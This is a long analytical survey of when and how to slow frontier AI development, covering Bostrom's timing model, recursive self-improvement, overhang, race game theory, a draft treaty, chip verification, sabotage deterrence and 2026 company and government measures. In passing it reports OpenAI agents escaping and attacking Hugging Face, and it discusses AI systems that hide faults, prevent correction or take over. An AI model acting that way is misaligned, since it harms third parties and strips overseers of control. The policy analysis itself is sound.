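In the first version of the illustration, the best time to proceed is when the remaining risk is 1.7%. Binder reached a similar conclusion in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should rationally accept bigger risks.

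### Bostrom on the best time to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) looks at timing only from the point of view of people alive today. This is a large change from his maxipok rule, which was mainly about humanity's long-term future. He doesn't claim that only existing people's interests matter, and he leaves the effects on future generations for later work.

He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so never building it isn't safe for anyone now alive. In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine cuts everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Launching now beats never launching if (1 − *x*)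 × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the risk of disaster, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom then asks how long to wait. If launch happens after *t* years, expected remaining life is:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

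Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ is the risk of disaster today and *r* is how fast safety work reduces it. The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Expected life is longest at:

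*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a quarter each year, this gives a delay of about 3.3 years, after which the launch would carry a risk of nearly 8%. The delay is shorter than the eight or nine years in the illustration above because that calculation included only dangers to civilisation, at 0.5% a year, whereas Bostrom counts every individual death.

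The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate pace. With a starting risk of 50%, Bostrom would launch at once if the risk fell by 1% a year, because waiting would achieve little. He would wait 9.4 years if it fell by 10% a year, and 1.7 years if it fell by 90% a year, because most of the risk would be gone by then.

He also varies what people value. The table shows the best delay when the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

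| Assumption | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| People value future years less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after superintelligence is twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years |
| Each extra year adds less value than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

A steady rate of safety progress is unrealistic, so in a later model Bostrom assumes that progress is fastest just after AGI becomes available, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with the work. He suggests there might be weeks or months of very rapid progress, and perhaps another year of fast progress, before the easiest problems run out. In many versions of this model, the best approach, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years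 before deploying it widely.

He adds that people's interests differ, and that those who are old, ill or poor would generally gain from an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Much of the criticism is about what Bostrom leaves out. Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues in a LessWrong discussion of the paper that people now alive want their children to be happy and the world not to end, as well as long and pleasant lives for themselves. He says that in the surgery analogy, a social planner decides on the operation without regard to the patient's wishes.

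Another commenter says that the ethical framework settles the answer, because if only existing people's lifespans count and only AI can extend them, it is obviously worth gambling nearly everything on AI. Bostrom replies that he wouldn't endorse this framework as the whole of ethics, but that it may be part of a more plausible view. He adds that philosophers often work out what a single position implies.

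That is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it limits how much we can conclude from it. Most people would consider human extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths, but the formula treats them alike. Giving extinction extra weight would justify a longer wait.

Some commenters also object that death isn't the worst possible result, because AI might let a few powerful people dominate everyone else forever. If a failed launch were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, the highest acceptable risk in the simplest model would fall from 97% to 49%.

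Superintelligence might also not be the only way to much longer lives. One commenter complains that Bostrom models many rates of safety progress but treats medical breakthroughs as a side case. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. He thinks AI short of superintelligence might help develop such medicine, and sees this as another reason to start any pause as late as possible.

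The results also depend heavily on the rate of safety progress, which nobody knows how to measure. The paper is therefore much better evidence about which considerations matter than about how many years to wait. Bostrom says it doesn't support any particular policy.

He also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. It might come too early, so that people see no benefit and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work might move to less careful countries or to the military. A temporary pause might become permanent, because each time the launch date arrives, people may prefer to wait a little longer. He finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he notes that such leads currently last only a few months.

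### How strongly AI speeds up its own development

Pausing late works only if somebody can stop in time, which depends on how quickly AI would improve once it does much of the AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how close AI is to "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps getting faster even if developers add no more researchers or training chips.

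Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback loop between AI and AI research into three steps and multiply their strengths. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is more than 1.

1. The return to research is how much training efficiency improves when research effort grows by 1%. Both have been roughly tripling each year, so the estimate is 1.
2. The second step is how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable.
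3. The third is how much capability grows when training becomes more efficient. The estimate is 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The second step is the least certain. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was not clear that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated that a newer model made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

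At 9%, a 10% improvement in training efficiency would lead to a further improvement of nearly 6%, then one of about 3%, and so on, with the fading gains adding up to less than 25%. At 15%, the gains would never fade.

The fourfold estimate is probably too high, and it describes people's productivity, while research also depends on chips for experiments. Both considerations suggest that the true figure is below 9%. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing, so the latest models may contribute much more per point. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive. Anthropic's employees guessed gains of up to 12 times, but for a later model, which would need more than a tenfold gain to reach the threshold.

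METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) describes the calibration as very loose and only a first draft, and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also end soon. If training has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one, even reducing that part's cost to zero would only double overall efficiency. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, and notes that many researchers think agents have picked only the low-hanging ones.

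A contest to train a small language model as fast as possible provides some experimental support for this. In that contest, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, the models made only small further improvements. METR estimated, very roughly, that people needed 16 hours of work for each 1% gain.

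Acceleration might also be limited to work that computers can easily check, such as software and mathematics. That would reduce its effect on the economy but wouldn't necessarily make it safe, since computers can also easily check the work of finding weaknesses in software.

Overall, the evidence suggests that no self-sustaining acceleration had begun by mid-2026, but we can infer little from it about 2027. AI can still improve quickly without one as companies add chips and staff. A self-sustaining acceleration would leave less time to put safeguards in place, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also warns that full self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control.

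The speed of progress matters for every policy on pace. If capability rises by four points a quarter and testing takes a quarter, a ceiling needs a margin of at least four points. If progress becomes three times as fast, the margin must be at least 12 points. Fast progress is also a problem for Bostrom's late pause, because the period between AGI and something much more dangerous might be too short to negotiate in. Developers would therefore have to decide beforehand what would trigger the pause and who could order it.

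### What builds up during a slowdown

An overhang is a stock of unused resources that lets capability jump suddenly once a restriction ends. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the example of the web, which went from an obscure technical standard to a household name very quickly because many people already had computers and modems.

A pause in AI development could create an overhang if manufacturers kept making chips. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues. At that rate, it would be 36 times as large after three years. Researchers might also find better training methods during the pause without being allowed to use them at full scale. Bostrom worries that progress after the pause would then be explosive and more dangerous than if AI had advanced steadily. People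 would also have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems first.

Davidson's "dry tinder" version of this objection (2026) is that chips that pile up during a slowdown make a broken agreement more dangerous. In an invented example, a country that broke an agreement on its first day would need 18 months to build superintelligence, and other countries would need six months to notice and respond, which would leave them a year to spare. If the country broke the agreement after three more years of chip production, it might need only four months, and the others would respond two months too late.

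Extra chips could also strengthen the feedback loop, because a country that had stockpiled them for years would be less likely to run short of computing power for experiments.

The main reply is that knowledge of alignment accumulates too. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a quarter each year, it is 8.4% after three years. The sudden jump would have to make development about 2.4 times as dangerous to cancel that gain. If safety research stalled after two years, 1.8 times as dangerous would be enough.

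This reply is strong if the slowdown ends as planned, since developers can then use what they have learned and raise capability in steps. It is weaker if the deal collapses. Whoever breaks the deal will be in a hurry and may skip precautions that slow them down, even if the research is public. Methods developed on weaker models may also fail on much stronger ones, and a sudden jump in capability leaves little time to find out whether they do.

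The overhang objection therefore counts most against a long pause that restricts training but lets chips pile up. It counts less against a rising ceiling, because developers use some of the new chips as the limit goes up, and the world gets used to more capable systems gradually. Restricting chip production as well would keep the stock smaller, but hospitals and businesses would then have less computing power for the AI systems that are already safe to use.

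## Coordination between companies and between states

A long delay makes sense only if rivals also slow down, but rivals may race even when they would all prefer that nobody did.

### Why rivals who prefer restraint may still race

Suppose two AI developers each decide whether to restrain themselves or race. The table gives invented payoffs for one developer, and the other's payoffs are the same.

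| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer restrains itself | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

Two rival developers each do best if both hold back. But if one thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is above two thirds. A developer that is 60% sure its rival will hold back expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races. If the rival reasons the same way, both end up with 2 instead of 4. Game theorists call this an assurance game because each player would hold back if assured that the other would too.

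Coordination is harder with more rivals. If a developer needs four rivals to hold back and gives each an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all four will is only about 66%.

Promises are of limited help because a developer that has already decided to race also has a reason to promise restraint. It gets 3 if its rival holds back and only 2 if the rival races. A visible act that requires some sacrifice is better evidence of good intentions.

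Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the first superintelligence would bring a lasting military advantage. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is better whatever the rival does, since it yields 5 instead of 4 against a restrained rival and 2 instead of 0 against a racing one. Trust doesn't help, because a developer certain that its rival will hold back still does best by racing.

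Verification can remove the incentive to cheat. If the rival detects cheating with probability *q* and responds by racing, which leaves both with 2, cheating is worth 5 − 3*q* on average. This is less than the 4 from complying if *q* is above one third.

Some trust is still necessary, because a developer that holds back while its rival cheats gets 2 if it notices in time and 0 if it doesn't. Holding back is better if *p* is above 2(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*).

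| Chance of detecting cheating | How sure a developer must be that its rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 33% | 100% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 22% |
| 90% | 11% |

With a 50% chance of detecting defection, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma requires as much trust as it does in the assurance game with no detection. With a 90% chance, even deeply suspicious rivals could cooperate.

The other parties must detect cheating early enough to respond. In Davidson's example of an agreement broken after three years of chip production, detection came too late. False alarms also do damage. If one ended the agreement a tenth of the time, mutual restraint would be worth 3.8, and the chance of detecting real cheating would have to exceed 40%.

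Whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. If mutual cooperation is worth 4, and racing alone is worth 5 when it succeeds but 0 when it ends in disaster, then racing alone is worth less than cooperating once the risk of disaster exceeds 20%. A developer who puts the risk at 5% sees a prisoner's dilemma, while one who puts it at 30% sees an assurance game. Shared evidence of danger could therefore make cooperation easier, even if neither side came to like the other. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, however, information about who is ahead made the race riskier.

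### Four ways the world might respond

The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, compares four scenarios in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The last column gives the team's ratings.

| Scenario | What it requires | How it could fail | Risk of losing control / misuse / war / harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then use them | Too few countries agree, or the halt ends before anyone solves alignment | Low / low / low / medium |
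| US national project | The US government races ahead and gains control of AI worldwide | The project loses its lead, its AI or its democratic constraints, or provokes a war | High / low / high / high |
| Light touch | Companies continue with little regulation | Companies race and dangerous models spread | High / high / medium / medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Countries can see and disrupt each other's projects | Projects become hidden or well defended, or an attack escalates | Medium / low / high / medium |

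The ratings are judgements by a group that already favoured a halt, so they are more useful as a list of what to examine than as evidence for the ranking. The list of requirements for a national project is more persuasive. The project would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep its models from terrorists, avoid war, solve alignment, turn its lead into decisive power and prevent a power grab at home. If each had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of achieving all six would be about 26%.

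The team also separates the ability to halt AI development from the decision to do so. An off switch is the technical, legal and institutional machinery for a halt. A government that sees no need for a halt today could still want an off switch, because it could help against terrorism or in an emergency. Building one takes time, so a government that waited until it was convinced of the danger might be unable to act.

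### A treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out the halt as a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead it through a joint executive council, which other powerful states could join. Both countries are essential to the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only those two countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

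The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of California's threshold for the most advanced models. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. The 10²⁴ limit is deliberately strict because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous system. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models whose weights anyone can download, took four to five times as much computing as the limit allows.

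A limit on computing alone would soon become too weak. The computing needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold each year, so in a little over four years a training run at the lower threshold could achieve what now requires a run at the upper threshold. A single discovery can cut it faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They therefore propose also banning research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification, while exempting specialised uses such as self-driving cars.

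The halt could last for decades. Conditions for lifting it might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and wide agreement that the methods work. Scher and colleagues reject a short pause in which AI does the alignment research, because early systems might not be able to solve the hardest problems, and systems that could might themselves be dangerous.

Proponents of the treaty acknowledge that it has serious drawbacks. It would give up benefits from AI, surrender the American lead, disrupt financial markets and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments new powers to track chips and researchers. Proponents respond to this last objection that the present path could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and controllable. Otherwise, the treaty would certainly increase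 surveillance in order to prevent a speculative outcome.

The treaty could fail because of a country that never joined or a secret project inside one that did. Even the suspicion of a secret project could make it fail, because leaders would have to weigh the danger of waiting against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. The treaty therefore depends on verification that is good enough to reassure members as well as catch cheating.

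### Checking chips and data centres

Chips are the natural thing to check, because they are expensive, specialised and physically large in the numbers that leading models require. Scher and colleagues describe three tasks:

1. **Find the chips that already exist.** Governments would combine sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers.
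2. **Register new ones.** This is easier, because few companies can make them.
3. **Check what they are doing.** Inspectors in data centres would distinguish running an existing model from training a new one.

Any group of more than 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. As a rough estimate, if each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴ calculations, whereas 1,000 hidden chips would need 12 days. But the 16 would pass the lower threshold of 10²² in about a week, so the rule protects the upper threshold much better than the lower one.

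Registering new chips would not be enough, even if they soon outnumbered the old ones, because the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not their share of the total. Governments also could not rely on owners to report their old chips voluntarily, since each country would assume the other was hiding some.

| Method | What it could reveal | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Register of new chips | Where chips go after they leave the factory | Fairly practical, given the few manufacturers |
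| Search for existing chips | Undeclared data centres | Possible but difficult, and harder as chips spread |
| Inspectors in data centres | Forbidden training on declared chips | Most practical at first, but intrusive |
| Tamper-resistant monitoring built into chips | The same, with fewer visits | Still in development |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Forbidden research | Ready to use, but least certain |

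Research is the hardest to check because a new training method may leave nothing but a few files. It is easier to monitor because few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, are able to contribute. Inspectors could also check permitted training runs for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that somebody had carried out forbidden research.

The methods don't have to be individually reliable. If three independent checks each had a 15% chance of exposing a secret project, there would be a 39% chance that at least one exposed it, which is above the one-third threshold in the game. Real checks are less independent, because a state that hides a building well probably also hides its electricity use well.

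Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that their proposed treaty would work technically if governments adopted it at once. Nobody had tried such a system at scale, and their judgement becomes less secure with time. At the growth rate Cunningham and colleagues cite, the world has since added more than twice the AI computing power it had then. Governments can begin with registers and inspections now, but they cannot yet check remotely what a data centre is training.

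### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Countries that can't agree might still restrain each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction.

A state that sees its rival nearing superintelligence has two dangers to fear: the rival may lose control of the system and harm everyone, or keep control and become powerful enough to dominate everyone else. The threatened state therefore has a strong reason to disable the project first. Knowing this, neither side would start such a project. Sabotage could begin with covert interference and cyberattacks, with physical attacks on data centres as a last resort.

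In the game, sabotage reduces the value of racing alone. Suppose a wrecked project leaves its owner with a payoff of 1. If sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, racing alone is worth 5 − 4*s*, which is less than 4 when *s* is above a quarter. A rival with a 60% chance of noticing the project and a 50% chance of disabling it if noticed would succeed 30% of the time, so racing alone would be worth 3.8. If better security cut the chance of disabling a noticed project to 30%, sabotage would succeed only 18% of the time, and racing alone would again be worth more than 4.

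Good security is therefore a problem for deterrence. MIRI's team points out that projects would need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but not so much that other states couldn't monitor or disrupt them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain as a deterrent, which would be dangerously unstable. If other companies copy the tighter security that OpenAI introduced after its own agents escaped, this situation becomes more likely.

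MIRI's team lists three precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These show that states do attack dangerous projects, but are weaker evidence that the threat of an attack would stop the United States or China, since none of the three targets had a large nuclear arsenal to retaliate with, and North Korea built its weapons anyway.

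Deterrence is attractive because it needs no treaty and little goodwill. But a threat gives nobody a reason to share evidence, and a false alarm leads to an attack instead of an inspection. Deterrence seems most useful as a temporary restraint while governments negotiate something better.

### What AI companies did in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026, mostly unilaterally. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the company's actions in August: its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. The company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. An 11-day pause that began that month also stopped internal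 use of its most capable models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

These sacrifices are more convincing than a promise, but they were responses to OpenAI's own failures, so they are weak evidence of whether it would hold back when nothing had gone wrong. Rivals also couldn't track them closely. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October. A competitor that had matched the pause and waited for an announcement would have stayed paused for three weeks while OpenAI trained.

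In September Amodei tried to turn such actions into a joint policy. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps, each needing agreement from more parties than the one before:

- Each company gives outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's, much as some banks have government supervisors on their premises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
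- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

He thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The essay links to a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A letter can show rivals that others share their worries, but it doesn't oblige its signatories to do anything.

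Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. That would protect the public from misuse but not affect the race inside the laboratories.

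Competition law is an obstacle to the second step because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Evaluators could prepare for coordination by letting each company learn whether the others keep their promises. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi praises the commitment but says neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

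By late November Anthropic had gone further on its own, delaying its next model by six weeks. The delay is better evidence of willingness to hold back than OpenAI's pauses because it was not a response to an incident. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account from Freedom Bunker, adds that Anthropic has put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it is better at spotting misuse. The company also bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from helping to develop later models for 14 days, except in safety work.

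A waiting period is meant to keep AI from speeding up its own development so much that people can't study each model. If a company produces a new generation every four months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and by less if older models and human researchers kept working during the wait. Anthropic's own 14-day rule is therefore mainly a demonstration. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would lengthen the cycle by at most 50% to 75%.

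Not all of Anthropic's rivals had followed. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. Both Anthropic and OpenAI say they want to moderate the pace rather than stop.

Some critics object to companies setting the pace at all. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should not regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Others fear that regulation would favour the same firms. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, says that leading laboratories with many lawyers would end up writing the rules, and that Amodei ignores the problem of controlling officials who can stop AI.

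Amodei (2026) accepts part of Karpf's point. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a wider requirement to pace development. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and he thinks people can build it safely. Zvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Such a pause would remove the first objection, leaving only his belief that advanced AI can be built safely.

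Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may help either proposal, but President Trump could still veto a bill.

### What governments did

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. It describes four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. None of these limits how fast companies may develop AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it has no legal force, sets no penalties, and does not settle the choice of auditors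 or the details of what they must test.

The signatories met officials on 3 December and agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company should have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its controls and aim to have its board committee meet. Dates make a voluntary agreement easier to judge because outsiders can at least see who misses them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, 120 days after Trump announced it.

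The United States and China agreed in September to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

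Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

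An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as Beijing mistaking a runaway American system's attack on Chinese computers for a deliberate strike. It would not reveal whether either country was secretly training a more powerful model.

| Measure in 2026 | Who took part | Is it binding? | Main effect on coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses and shelved model | One company | No | Some evidence of restraint, after failures |
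| Anthropic's delay and 14-day rule | One company | No | Stronger evidence of restraint |
| Embedded evaluators | Two companies, through separate promises | No | Could help to detect broken promises |
| White House accord | Six companies and the US government | No | Common checks on safety, with no limit on pace |
| US–China talks and incident channel | Two governments | No enforcement announced | Fewer misunderstandings, without inspections |
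| US limits on chip exports | One government | Yes, for companies under US law | Slows a rival without its consent |

The joint measures are therefore voluntary, and the one binding measure targets the country whose cooperation a treaty would need. In the game's terms, companies gained some reasons to trust each other in 2026, but there was very little verification between states. The proposed laws would help American companies most, because each would know that its domestic rivals faced the same limits.

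### The argument that slowing down forfeits the lead

Trump's main objection is that the United States is ahead and would give up its advantage. He answered Amodei's first essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). In Shenzhen he acknowledged that AI has some bad elements that need careful management, but said the United States would not allow any global regulation that might control or restrain it (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*). Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent also argues that leading American models are the best protection against dangerous Chinese models already used in cyberattacks.

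The short American lead in AI is a strong argument against a long unilateral pause. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay across the whole American industry would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it, and four such delays could use up all of it. A country that fell behind would lose its influence over how others develop AI, and the risk from careless developers would remain.

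The argument is weaker against a short delay. Bessent himself says that China is probably many years behind in making chips. If so, the United States has some time to spare, and export controls may give it more. Amodei wants to slow down at home while restricting chip exports and protecting models from theft. Neither he nor Trump proposes giving up the American lead.

A joint slowdown would not forfeit the lead in the same way, since the follower would have to slow down too. But the leader would have to stop extending its lead, and the follower would have to accept staying behind, which China has little reason to do. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted by Alberto, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Export controls that give safety research more time therefore also make Chinese restraint less likely. An agreement would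 probably have to offer China something in return, such as access to chips in data centres that both sides could inspect.

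## Planning when the future is uncertain

Nobody knows whether the United States and China will reach an agreement on AI, how hard alignment will be, or how quickly AI will improve. Anyone who wants a safe outcome has to act before finding out. They can write a full plan, adopt a set of measures that would help in many futures, or take one step at a time and correct mistakes as they appear.

### Plans, playbooks and step-by-step adjustment

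A full plan covers every stage from the present to a safe outcome, so readers can check whether the stages fit together. They might notice, for example, that a treaty would start counting chips only after most of them had disappeared into private buildings. A full plan can be a recommendation rather than a forecast, as AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is. *Introducing Plan A* suggests treating that plan as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes banning data centres, voters can ask what outcome the politician expects and whether it is at least as good as the one in *AI 2040*.

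Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, argued in 2023 for a "playbook" instead. Someone who wants to start a company needs a plan, because doing nothing will certainly not produce a company. Karnofsky didn't think AI was like that. He saw a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety barely grew, so he looked for measures that would improve the odds whether or not the others worked. He chose four: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. If better security meant that thieves needed months to steal a model, for instance, careful developers would gain time even without any agreed standards. (Karnofsky pointed out that his wife is Anthropic's president, which gives him an interest in the careful company.)

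Suppose the risk of disaster is 40% and each of the four measures removes a fifth of the remaining risk. Together they reduce it to 16%. If one of them achieves nothing, the other three still reduce it to 20%. In a plan where every step depends on the one before, a single failure could eliminate the entire benefit.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom described the third approach in 1959 as "muddling through". Officials usually compare a few options that differ slightly from what they already do, choose one, watch the results and adjust, rather than working out the best policy from first principles. They don't need to agree on a final goal or predict distant effects. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar view of AI. They argued in 2025 that AI is a normal technology, which will take decades to change the economy because people and organisations adapt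 slowly. They would rather make society resilient and gather evidence than adopt drastic measures that could do great harm if the fear of superintelligence proved mistaken.

Muddling through works as long as people can undo their mistakes. Suppose governments and companies make 100 important decisions about AI, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If one mistake in 200 is permanent, there is a 5% chance that they make at least one permanent mistake. If one in 20 is permanent, the chance is 39%. Supporters and critics of muddling through can therefore agree on how often people err and still reach opposite conclusions. Most of the choices examined earlier are at least partly reversible, but losing control to AI would not be.

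Developers can also try to make more mistakes reversible. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes this for early AGI, comparing safeguards to the bumpers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers would accept that they might build or release a misaligned model, and make detecting and correcting the misalignment their top priority. The strategy suits systems that people can still switch off and retrain, but it offers much less protection against a system that can hide its faults or prevent correction.

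The three approaches can be combined. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends testing each strategy against several plausible futures, because neither experts nor forecasters can predict AI reliably. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for one responsible company, including which decisions should change if events turn out differently. It seems sensible to adjust step by step where mistakes would do little harm, and to plan in advance for the few irreversible decisions.

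### Milestones

A planner who can't see the whole route can aim for a milestone, an intermediate state from which the rest of the path is easier. Carlsmith calls these waystations. His list includes:

- **A global pause**, which would give every kind of safety work more time.
- **Enhanced human labour**, in which people become better at research. One distant possibility is whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software.
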